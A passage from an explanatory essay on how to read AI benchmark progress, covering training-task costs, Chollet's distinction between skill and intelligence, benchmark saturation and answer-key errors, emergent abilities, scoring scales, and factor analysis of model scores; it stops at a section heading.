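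People who build training tasks give mixed accounts of whether practice on one task improves performance on others. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should have skills in common, which makes sense only if practice carries over between them. A founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but improve other abilities less than some other tasks do.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses a US government database that divides work into 18,797 job tasks. As a rough calculation, suppose that practice on one task never carried over to another and that each task needed 1,000 exercises. At $200 to $2,000 per exercise, the exercises would cost about $4 billion to $38 billion. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per exercise. At that rate, computing would add about $45 billion.

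The figure of 1,000 is only an assumption, and many of the job tasks are physical. But the industry could afford the total, given that one company may spend $19 billion a year on computing for research. Developers could in principle buy a wide range of skills one at a time, and the resulting model would look much like a generally capable one until someone gave it a task that no one had paid for. If practice on one task also improves performance on others, developers would need to buy much less.

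### How practice can buy skill without intelligence

The third premise is that a score can rise while general ability stays the same. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, made the best-known case for it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes skill, which is how well a system performs a particular task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it learns new skills.

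A program could learn to multiply two-digit numbers by storing each question it sees along with the answer. For a question it had not stored, it would give the answer to the most similar one it had. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so on random questions the program would score about 10% after practising on 810 pairs, about 50% after 4,050 and 100% after all 8,100. If it had stored 47 × 61 but not 47 × 62, it would answer 47 × 62 with 2,867 instead of 2,914.

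The score rises steadily to the top, but the program is no better at learning than when it started. Keeping the test questions secret would not reveal the problem, because they would come from the same 8,100 pairs. A test on three-digit numbers would reveal it, because there are 810,000 pairs of those and the program would score close to zero until someone paid for more practice. A child who had learned long multiplication from a few dozen examples could do both tests.

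Chollet uses a similar example, a table that matches each new situation to the nearest one it has stored. He argues that the table could master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited practice. Developers can also obtain skill without practice by writing their own knowledge into the program, as the engineers of the chess computer Deep Blue did, but then the intelligence belongs to the engineers.

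#### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet's definition accounts for both routes. It measures how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what the system knows about the tasks before it starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. The difficulty of generalising depends on how much the test situations differ from those the system has already met. If two systems reach the same score from the same starting knowledge, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

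The multiplication program needed 8,100 examples to answer 8,100 questions, so it did not generalise at all, whereas the child learned to answer more than 800,000 questions from a few dozen examples.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that an idea as broad as intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. The argument about benchmarks depends only on the weaker claim, because if learning efficiently is even part of general ability, a score that leaves out the amount of practice misses something important.

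Chollet's argument also raises a problem for scales that combine many tests. Psychologists infer general intelligence because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, but they assume that people have not practised for the tests. AI developers usually know the tasks in advance and can practise all of them. Chollet therefore did not think that covering several tasks was enough to make GLUE and SuperGLUE measures of general ability. The same objection applies to comparing Epoch AI's index to an IQ test.

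#### People prepare for exams too

Chollet argues that we can trust exam results even though people practise for them, because we know something about how people learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used more general abilities to learn it, and those abilities would help with other things. A chess program, however, may have reached the same level using methods that help with nothing else.

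The amount of practice also matters. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play. A person who played ten hours a day for ten years would accumulate about four years. Even so, the system could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Once the public could play against it, ordinary players found within days how to beat it reliably.

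But the exam comparison still holds in some cases. Chollet accepts that performance on a task is the right thing to measure if the task is all anyone wants from the system. A business that needs software to process expense claims has little reason to care how many practice claims the software needed. How the software learned matters when people use its score to predict how it will handle unfamiliar work.

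Chollet's examples prove that practice can raise scores without intelligence, but not that it has done so in today's models. In 2019 he thought that deep-learning systems, which include language models, were conceptually similar to his table, although he allowed that later methods might generalise better. A simple table could not rebuild a large program from its documentation, as models have done in MirrorCode. ARC Prize, which now runs the ARC-AGI tests, nevertheless keeps Chollet's definition and his warning that developers can "buy" skill with unlimited data. It remains uncertain how much of each gain is of the kind that the table could make.

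### What the tests leave out

Even if practice carries over, it may carry over mainly to tasks like those in benchmarks. Benchmark makers prefer tasks they can describe briefly and mark reliably. Those are also the easiest to practise, so we should expect models to improve on them fastest. A forecast that applies the rate of progress on benchmarks to work in general will then be too optimistic.

The selection is strongly skewed. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined 43 benchmarks for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. They used a language model to match a sample of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks to occupations. Most of the benchmarking effort went into computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of American jobs. By their estimate, 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the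 benchmark examples involved management. For legal work the figures were 70% and 0.3%. They conclude that what gets tested depends more on convenience than on economic value, and that tasks that are easy to specify and check get most of the attention.

Mercor found equally large gaps with a different selection of benchmarks. It chose 29 that models had not saturated and limited the number from each field so that programming would not dominate. Only 924 of the 18,797 job tasks, or about 5%, had at least five benchmark questions. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. It calls the results provisional because its list of benchmarks is incomplete, which makes coverage look lower than it is. Mercor sells evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps.

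Mercor's results differ somewhat from those of Wang and colleagues on what drives the selection of tasks. In Mercor's sample, benchmarks were more likely to cover tasks from occupations with a large total wage bill. They covered many of the tasks of lawyers but almost none of those of legal secretaries or court clerks. Money therefore seems to affect which tasks are chosen, as does convenience, at least when programming does not dominate the sample.

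None of this shows that models are failing to improve at the untested work. Programming is useful in many other jobs, and companies such as Halluminate are turning work that once seemed too messy to grade into tasks with graders. Some work may seem impossible to grade only because current attempts are too poor for a grader to tell better from worse. Still, neither the tested nor the untested tasks are a random sample of all tasks, so rapid progress on one group is limited evidence about the other.

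### The first-step fallacy

An older objection applies even if every gain is honest and nobody has trained for the test. In 2012 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus discussed what the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had called the first-step fallacy. This is the belief that AI research has been moving along a continuum with true AI at its end, so that any improvement in a program counts as progress towards it. Dreyfus quoted his brother Stuart, an engineer, who said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

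The monkey does get closer to the moon, and a taller tree would bring it closer still, but no tree is tall enough. Reaching the moon requires a different method. Similarly, a method can raise a score from 20% to 80% even if it could never produce general intelligence. Dreyfus saw common sense as the recurring obstacle.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the argument for the era of deep learning in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first of the four fallacies she blames for overconfident predictions is treating progress on a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. She points out that people had described Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in this way. She adds that benchmark names encourage the mistake. GLUE stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation, so readers can easily take a high score as evidence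 of general language understanding, although the test covers only limited versions of that ability.

The argument is about what partial success implies, and it doesn't predict where any particular line of research will lead. Mitchell's own examples turned out differently from each other. Chess researchers learned from Deep Blue how to build a chess program, but Chollet notes that neither the program nor the knowledge behind it could be extended beyond similar board games. Developers extended the approach behind GPT-3 into models that write software, answer graduate-level science questions and use other programs. People called both systems first steps, but the systems' success at the time was not enough to show which of them really was one. Researchers had to try the methods on other tasks to find out.

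## The view that the measuring instrument makes the steps

On the third reading, the staircase is mostly evidence about tests, because the way researchers choose, mark and replace them would make even steady progress look like steps.

Scores on old questions rule out the stronger claim that stair-stepping is no evidence of progress at all. When the MATH collection of competition problems appeared in March 2021, the best score its makers reported was 6.9%, by GPT-2. OpenAI's o3 later scored 99.2% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 of those problems, according to data that Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) collected for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They also record contamination as a known problem with that test. Even so, choosing or retiring questions could not add 92 points to the score on essentially the same problems. A more defensible version of the view is that models are improving, but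 the tests determine where each step starts, how steep it looks and where it flattens.

### Why a new test starts low and then wears out

SuperGLUE dropped tasks that were too easy for BERT, and most makers of hard tests now do something similar. This can produce a step without any gain in ability. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and the makers keep only the 300 it missed. The model starts at zero on the new test. A rival that also answers 700 of the 1,000, but misses a somewhat different 300, might get 100 of the kept questions right. A chart would show a jump from 0% to 33% between two equally able models. The original model might also gain a few points on a second attempt, since its answers vary from run to run. Makers can weaken the effect by filtering against several models from different developers.

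Once a test is in use, its questions stop being informative at different times. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this process with a simple model. The power of one question to separate the leading models is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty and c is the capability of the frontier models. The exposure z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the question has become through leaks or targeted training. The function φ has a single peak, where difficulty equals capability, because a question, like a whole test, separates models only when it is neither too easy nor too hard for them. The validity of the whole benchmark, B, is the weighted sum of d over all its questions.

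Esposito and Zhang do not specify the exact shape of φ. This example uses φ(x) = exp(−x²) and a test of five equally weighted questions, with difficulties from 1 to 5 and no exposure.

| Capability of frontier models (c) | Validity of the test (B) | Share of validity from the two hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.77 | 22% |
| 5 | 1.39 | 99% |
| 7 | 0.02 | nearly 100% |

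Easy questions are the first to stop distinguishing between AI models, so a test may have five questions but only two that still help compare them. In the mathematical model, a score equals true quality plus a systematic bias plus random noise divided by B. B is much smaller at a capability of 7 than at 3, which makes the noise term almost a hundred times larger. Even with flawless marking, the score can then be useless for comparing the best models.

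Replacing worn-out questions gets harder as models improve. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises ever faster with its difficulty, because few experts can write good questions at the frontier. As support, they cite pay data from the training company micro1, in which the premium experts earned over their usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. If hard questions are this expensive, test makers have a reason to write them in large batches and use each batch until it wears out. The difficulty of the tests in use would then rise in steps.

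Esposito and Zhang do not fit the model to benchmark scores, so the model describes how tests could wear out without measuring how they have. It also assumes that capability rises, because the easy questions lose their value only when c increases. The model therefore cannot show that progress is an illusion, although it can explain why progress looks like a staircase.

### When the top scores are too close to call

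Akhtar and colleagues looked for the same deterioration in real leaderboards. They call a benchmark saturated if its top scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems reachable. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that level, they call it stagnated, because better models may spread the scores out again.

Their saturation index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, with the gap that chance alone might produce. The standard error of the gap is

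SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ m]

where m is the effective number of questions. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives R, and the index is exp(−R²). It equals 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues label a benchmark's saturation "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9.

The usual statistical formula would set m to the number of questions in the test, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of that number. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. If m were the full number of questions, the largest tests would have tiny standard errors and hardly ever count as saturated.

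They found 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports from major developers. They kept text-only tests that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others to cover missing types. Of the final 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 at 0.9 or above. The index was 0.92 for MATH-500 and 0.22 for Humanity's Last Exam.

#### How much the verdict depends on one choice

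On a 400-question test, the best model might score 90% and the fifth best 86%. Whether the calculation uses 400 or its square root, 20, completely changes the result.

| | Effective sample of 20 | All 400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 10.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Gap divided by its standard error (R) | 0.39 | 1.74 |
| Saturation index | 0.86 (high) | 0.05 (low) |

The same scores on the same test thus count as highly saturated or barely saturated. Even the low figure does not mean the two models reliably differ. Akhtar and colleagues also use a conventional significance test, which treats scores as alike unless R exceeds 1.96, and here R is 1.74.

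They checked how much this choice matters across all 60 benchmarks. The order from most to least saturated stayed nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept their label when every question counted. The rest must have moved to a lower label, since a larger m always reduces the index. MATH-500 would drop from 0.92 to about 0.14, which is labelled "low", although its top five models all score above 98%. The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on the square root, but comparisons of how saturated two benchmarks are depend on it much less.

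The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench, a test with regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top scores are around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation, but they still include LiveBench in the 29.

Leaderboards also leave out which questions each model missed, which could help separate models with close scores. In the example above, the best model missed 40 questions and the fifth best missed 56. If the weaker model missed the same 40 plus 16 more, the stronger one was right on all 16 questions where they differed, a result that would happen by chance about once in 30,000 times. If they missed entirely different questions, they differed on 96 and the stronger model was right on 56 of them, which would happen by chance about one time in eight. The scores are 90% and 86%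 in both cases. A benchmark that looks saturated from its scores may still separate models when researchers compare individual answers.

#### What goes with saturation

Akhtar and colleagues tested several explanations for why some benchmarks saturate and others do not. In a regression that included many properties, age and test size were the most consistent predictors. Multiple-choice and open-ended tests did not differ reliably in saturation. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age.

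Their evidence on age is weaker than this ranking suggests. The share of saturated benchmarks rises from 42.9% among those up to two years old to 54.5% among those over five, but the trend in the index is not statistically significant. Age could matter because developers keep optimising for a familiar test, as Akhtar and colleagues suggest, or because models have had longer to improve. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot identify the cause from their data.

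The link with test size is partly built into the formula. With the same top scores of 90% and 86%, the index is 0.93 for a test of 100 questions and 0.47 for a test of 10,000. The advice to build larger tests is sound, because they measure small gaps more precisely, but establishing that did not require a survey of leaderboards.

They also found no meaningful difference between public and private tests, and they warn benchmark makers against relying on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so one more or one fewer saturated test would change that group's saturation rate by 25 percentage points. They could easily have missed a large benefit from secrecy.

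### How wrong answers lower the ceiling

Scores can also flatten because the test contains mistakes. If an answer key is wrong or a grader rejects correct answers, even a perfect system loses marks. The noise ceiling is the highest score such a system could fairly reach.

FrontierMath had many errors even though mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, Epoch AI released a corrected version in June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrections and 5 removals among the 300 problems in the main collection. Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems, had 12 corrections and 7 removals.

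Epoch AI treats 57% as a perfect score on the main collection, which is a noise ceiling of this kind. In Tier 4 the error rate was 40%, which puts the ceiling at about 60%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on the main collection, two thirds of the 57% it could fairly have earned. These ceilings are approximate, since a model can match a wrong answer by making the same mistake as the problem's author.

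A low ceiling can make progress appear to stop. Suppose successive models solve 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% of the sound problems, and none of the faulty ones. With a ceiling of 57%, their scores are about 40%, 46%, 51% and 54%. A reader would see a curve levelling off with almost half the test still unsolved. When the makers correct the errors, the last model's score jumps to as much as 95%, though the model hasn't changed. The test's errors cause both the plateau and the jump. They also make models harder to tell apart by shrinking the gaps between their scores. The gap between the second and third models, for example, falls from ten points to fewer than six.

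Repairs to individual problems have moved scores in the same way. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. On one, five model configurations had not received credit for correct answers because of a fault in the grader. The other had an error in its wording, so Epoch AI reran it on the stronger models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists GPT-5.2 Pro among the models that gained credit on both. The set has 48 private problems, so the two corrections raised GPT-5.2 Pro's score by about four percentage points, although the model had not changed.

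Errors on this scale may be common. Epoch AI considers the original rate "comparable to error rates in other major ML benchmarks", according to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), and OpenAI found many faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The ranking of the models is often more reliable than their scores. If errors occur at random, they lower every model's score in roughly the same proportion and do not change the ranking.

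### How all-or-nothing marking creates jumps

Some steps seem too abrupt for steady growth to explain. In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to abilities they called emergent, which smaller models lack and larger ones have, and which nobody could predict by extending the trend from smaller models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes a benchmark on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Jumps like this worried safety researchers because a larger model might acquire a dangerous skill without warning.

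Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the way tests are marked creates many of these jumps. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model earns a mark only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right independently with probability p, its chance of earning the mark is p⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Score when all five must be right | Average number of wrong digits |
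|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The number of wrong digits falls by the same amount from each row to the next, but the all-or-nothing score rises 5 points between the first two rows and 41 between the last two. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that digits are not really independent, but real models followed the pattern closely.

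Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Scores jumped when the whole answer had to match, but the jumps disappeared when the researchers took the same outputs and counted the changes needed to correct each answer. They also created more test questions and found that even the small models performed above chance. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on 200 questions, so a short test can make a weak ability look absent.

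Schaeffer and colleagues next examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified there appeared under two all-or-nothing marking rules. One required the whole answer to match exactly, and the other required the model to rate the correct option as the most probable. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the probability a model assigns to each option. They also produced new "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a harsh enough marking rule.

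#### Jumps that survive a change of marking

Later work found thresholds that this argument does not explain. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared their benchmark scores with their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU and three other tests, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. On MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, the threshold remained when they measured the probability of the correct answer instead of counting correct choices. After the threshold, scores rose gradually rather than jumping.

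Another objection is that Schaeffer and colleagues used too strict a test for jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from successively larger models would fall below their threshold, although most people would call the last step a jump. It also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation, that it considers discontinuous under any measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in small models, appearing in several continuous measures at once.

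Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They trained hundreds of small models of different sizes on addition, then tested them on longer sums than they had been trained on. Models of the same size differed only in the random numbers used in training, yet at many sizes they split into a group that could handle the longer sums and a group that could not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so when one fails and the next size up succeeds, the change looks like a threshold even if it reflects luck in training. The two groups still appeared when error was measured on a continuous scale, so the jump is real for an individual model, but the size at which it appears depends partly on chance.

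Their experiment on MMLU also shows how a test's format can add a step. They made 80 copies of a small Qwen model, reset part of each to random values, and trained each one on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, some scored near zero and the others scored 25%, the level of guessing, or higher. Above 20%, all of them scored at about the level of guessing or better. The copies near zero scored below the level of guessing because they did not give valid multiple-choice answers. A model could therefore gain the first 25 points by learning how to answer, without knowing the subjects.

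All-or-nothing marking explains many of the jumps reported in 2022, but not all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking, among other things, whether a jump survives a change of metric and of prompt before treating it as a real change in the model. The arithmetic behind the argument still matters for tests of agents. If a programming task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it 67% of the time.

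### The Y-axis problem

Even with perfect answer keys and fair marking, a benchmark score has no natural unit. Equal steps on a thermometer are equal amounts of warming, but nobody has shown that a rise from 10% to 20% on a benchmark is the same gain in ability as a rise from 20% to 30%. This is the Y-axis problem, named after the vertical axis of a progress chart. If ten points represent a larger gain in some parts of the scale than in others, a bend in the curve may not reflect any change in the pace of progress.

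Imagine five models, each more able than the one before by the same amount, and two tests with 100 questions each. Every model answers all questions up to its level and none above it. The tests differ only in how many questions they have at each level.

| Model | Questions at this level, test A | Score on test A | Questions at this level, test B | Score on test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 40 | 40% |
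| 2 | 10 | 20% | 10 | 50% |
| 3 | 50 | 70% | 10 | 60% |
| 4 | 20 | 90% | 10 | 70% |
| 5 | 10 | 100% | 30 | 100% |

Test A seems to show a breakthrough with the third model followed by a slowdown, while Test B seems to show slow progress and then a breakthrough with the fifth. A designer could produce any rising curve from the same five models by choosing how many questions to put at each level. The tests can establish only the order of the models, which both get right.

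Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this problem affects every current measure of AI progress. Lewis thinks we can usually trust a benchmark to show that one model is better than another, but not by how much or how many times. We need to know the size of these differences to answer questions about acceleration, slowdown and the return on extra computing power.

Combining many tests into one scale does not fully solve the problem, because someone still has to decide how to convert percentages into units. Epoch AI uses a logistic curve, which counts a rise from 88% to 98% as nearly five times as large as a rise from 50% to 60%. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% counts the two rises equally, and Lewis points out that it fits the benchmark data about as well. By itself, this choice changes the details more than the overall trend.

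#### Whether the acceleration of 2024 was real

A bigger worry is that the tests change along with the models. Lewis suggests that Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons may both show the acceleration because they share a fault. From 2024, benchmark makers released many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, just as developers introduced models that were especially good at those skills. The newer benchmarks in Epoch AI's index also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones, so the index used different kinds of test before and after the acceleration.

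METR's measure also combines different kinds of task. The shortest are single software actions, and most of the others are longer projects. The apparent acceleration begins around when models mastered the shortest tasks. Longer projects should separate models more sharply, for the same reason that a 20-step task does. Steady improvement could therefore look faster once the score depended mainly on the longer projects.

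WeirdML, a single benchmark that Epoch AI used as a check, showed no acceleration, which fits Lewis's account. But Lewis calls the case far from conclusive, because a real acceleration measured with sharper tests would produce much the same results. The arrival of reasoning models could also plausibly have caused a real change. The agreement between the two measures is therefore still some evidence of an acceleration, but weaker evidence than it first appears.

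### Scales with natural units

One response is to measure something that already has a unit, and the best-known attempt uses time horizons. METR times skilled people on its tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds on half of its attempts. An hour is the same length anywhere on the scale, and zero means no time at all. Someone who wants to know when AI will be able to handle week-long programming projects can read the chart directly, without deciding what general capability is.

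Time horizons can mislead readers who treat hours as units of capability. Lewis notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, that update would have been a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On METR's tests, each additional 6% of the tasks that a model completes roughly doubles its time horizon, so results that form a fairly straight line when plotted as scores form a steep exponential curve when plotted as hours. Lewis suspects that the exponential reflects how people work, since the time a person needs grows very quickly as a task gets harder for them.

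Task length is also not a fixed unit, because skilled people can take very different amounts of time to do the same task. METR found that on work that came from maintaining its own software, its engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to time the tasks.

Games offer a different natural unit, the odds of winning. In chess, a lead of 100 points on the Elo rating scale means about a 64% chance of winning at any level of play. This unit works because being good at chess is almost the same as beating other players. It fails at the extremes, since the best chess programs never lose to people, but nobody would call them infinitely better at chess. It also works poorly for ordinary tests. A model that beats another on programming questions 999 times out of 1,000 has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but it may be only slightly better at programming.

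Lewis considers money the least bad measure. What customers will pay for an upgraded model shows what the upgrade is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. They can use that figure without converting it into units of ability.

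## Does a gain on one benchmark carry over to others?

If general capability is growing, a model that gets better at physics should usually get better at law and programming too, and a single measure of that capability should predict most of its scores. If each gain instead comes from developers' work on particular tasks, the improvement should be limited to those tasks and similar ones.

Scores on different kinds of tests tend to rise together. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

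### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods for finding how few numbers could account for a larger table of scores. It goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who in 1904 proposed a single general intelligence to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The invented scores below show how the method works for AI models.

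| Model | Physics | Law | Coding | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 |

The average on every test is 50. If we guess 50 for every score, the squared errors add up to 3,800. If we guess each model's own average, the total falls to 800. One number per model therefore explains 79% of the variance (3,000 of 3,800), and no other single number per model would do better here.

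The remaining errors have a pattern. Models A and D score 10 points above their averages in physics and 10 below in coding, while B and C do the opposite. A second number, which measures how far a model leans towards physics or coding, explains the other 21%. The average and this lean are the first and second components. With real data, a computer also has to find how much weight to give each test, and some of the variation is noise.

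### How much one number predicts

In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto extracted a few components from a fixed set of standard benchmarks and used them to predict results on other tasks, with a separate formula for each task. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) tried to predict any missing score from whichever scores a model already had. They collected 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, less than a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs. When they hid half of a model's scores and predicted them from the rest, the median error was 4.6 points. Predictions were best with two components and got worse with more.

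A few well-chosen tests predicted a model's other scores almost as well as a long list did. Using only GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1 and the programming contest site Codeforces, the median error was 3.9 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose those five using the same data, which makes the predictions look more accurate than they are. In a stricter test, they predicted the scores of 27 models from five of each model's own scores and data from before its release. The median error was 4.8 points, which is accurate enough to rank models roughly but not to distinguish those with similar scores.

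Other researchers have measured how much of the variance the first component explains. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used five well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten popular benchmarks, and *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) used 24 older ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos could calculate this share only for small groups of models that had all taken the same tests.

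| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 61 | 24 | 70% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | 78% to 90% |

In people, the first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in mental test scores, according to Krakauer. A higher share in models doesn't show that their intelligence is more unified than people's, because these samples mix weak old models with strong new ones. A psychologist who tested five-year-olds and adults together would also find that one component explained nearly all the variance.

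Suppose that in the invented scores, A and B are old models and C and D are new. Both new models beat both old ones on every test, so the physics and coding tests rank four of the six possible pairs the same way. Within each generation, the two tests give opposite rankings. A beats B at physics but loses at coding, and D does the same against C. All of the agreement therefore comes from the gap between generations. Epoch AI warns that its correlations have this weakness, since models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark.

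The common factor tends to explain less of the variance when researchers compare models from a narrower range of dates. On a set of four tests, Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. The earlier group contained only eight models and the later one four, so the drop is suggestive at best. Saturation could also have caused some of it, because when models all score near the top of a test, there is little variation for a common factor to explain.

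### What is left over

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at the variation that the first component doesn't explain. It uses only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half of the variance, much less than in the studies above. The second component was only borderline significant. It had high weights for tasks that involve operating a computer and low weights for understanding video and for the hardest mathematics.

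The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software, and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as a bit of evidence that getting better at one kind of task does not readily carry over to others.

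A much larger sample also showed both a general factor and factors specific to each benchmark. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. It compared six possible structures, including one general factor alone and six unrelated factors, one for each benchmark. A general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-back answers most accurately, though by a small margin.

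The general factor rose with model size in much the same way regardless of a model's architecture or who submitted it, as the argument from scaling predicts. But Hardy and colleagues also found that gains from scaling on one benchmark could come with worse performance on another.

Gains can be uneven even within one benchmark. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) grouped the questions of 19 multiple-choice tests by topic and measured how evenly 36 models performed across the groups. Larger models performed less evenly than smaller ones in the Qwen and Llama families, but more evenly in the Gemma and OLMo families. A rising average can therefore come from improvement across a whole subject or in a few of its topics, and which it is seems to depend on the developer.

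### How separate skills can produce a common factor

Psychologists have argued for a century about whether a common factor in test scores shows that a common ability exists. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson pointed out that tests would also correlate if they drew on overlapping sets of many small, independent abilities.

His argument poses a problem for the general-capability view of AI. Suppose there are 100 separate skills, that practising one never helps with another, and that each test draws equally on 60 of them chosen at random. Two tests will share 36 skills on average. If models differ at random in each skill, the correlation between the two tests will be 36 ÷ 60, or 0.6. This is close to the 0.68 that Epoch AI found between categories, even though the example assumes no general ability.

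The correlation would be even higher if some developers spent more than others on every ability. Customers want one model that can do many jobs, so a developer with a large budget will probably prepare for law, coding and physics at the same time. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce almost the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do that work for all of them.

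Forecasts depend on which world we are in. In the contingent world, models would keep improving at a wide range of tasks as long as developers could pay for the training. Improvement would slow if funding fell, and it would be slower in areas nobody paid for. In the deep world, those areas would improve anyway.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

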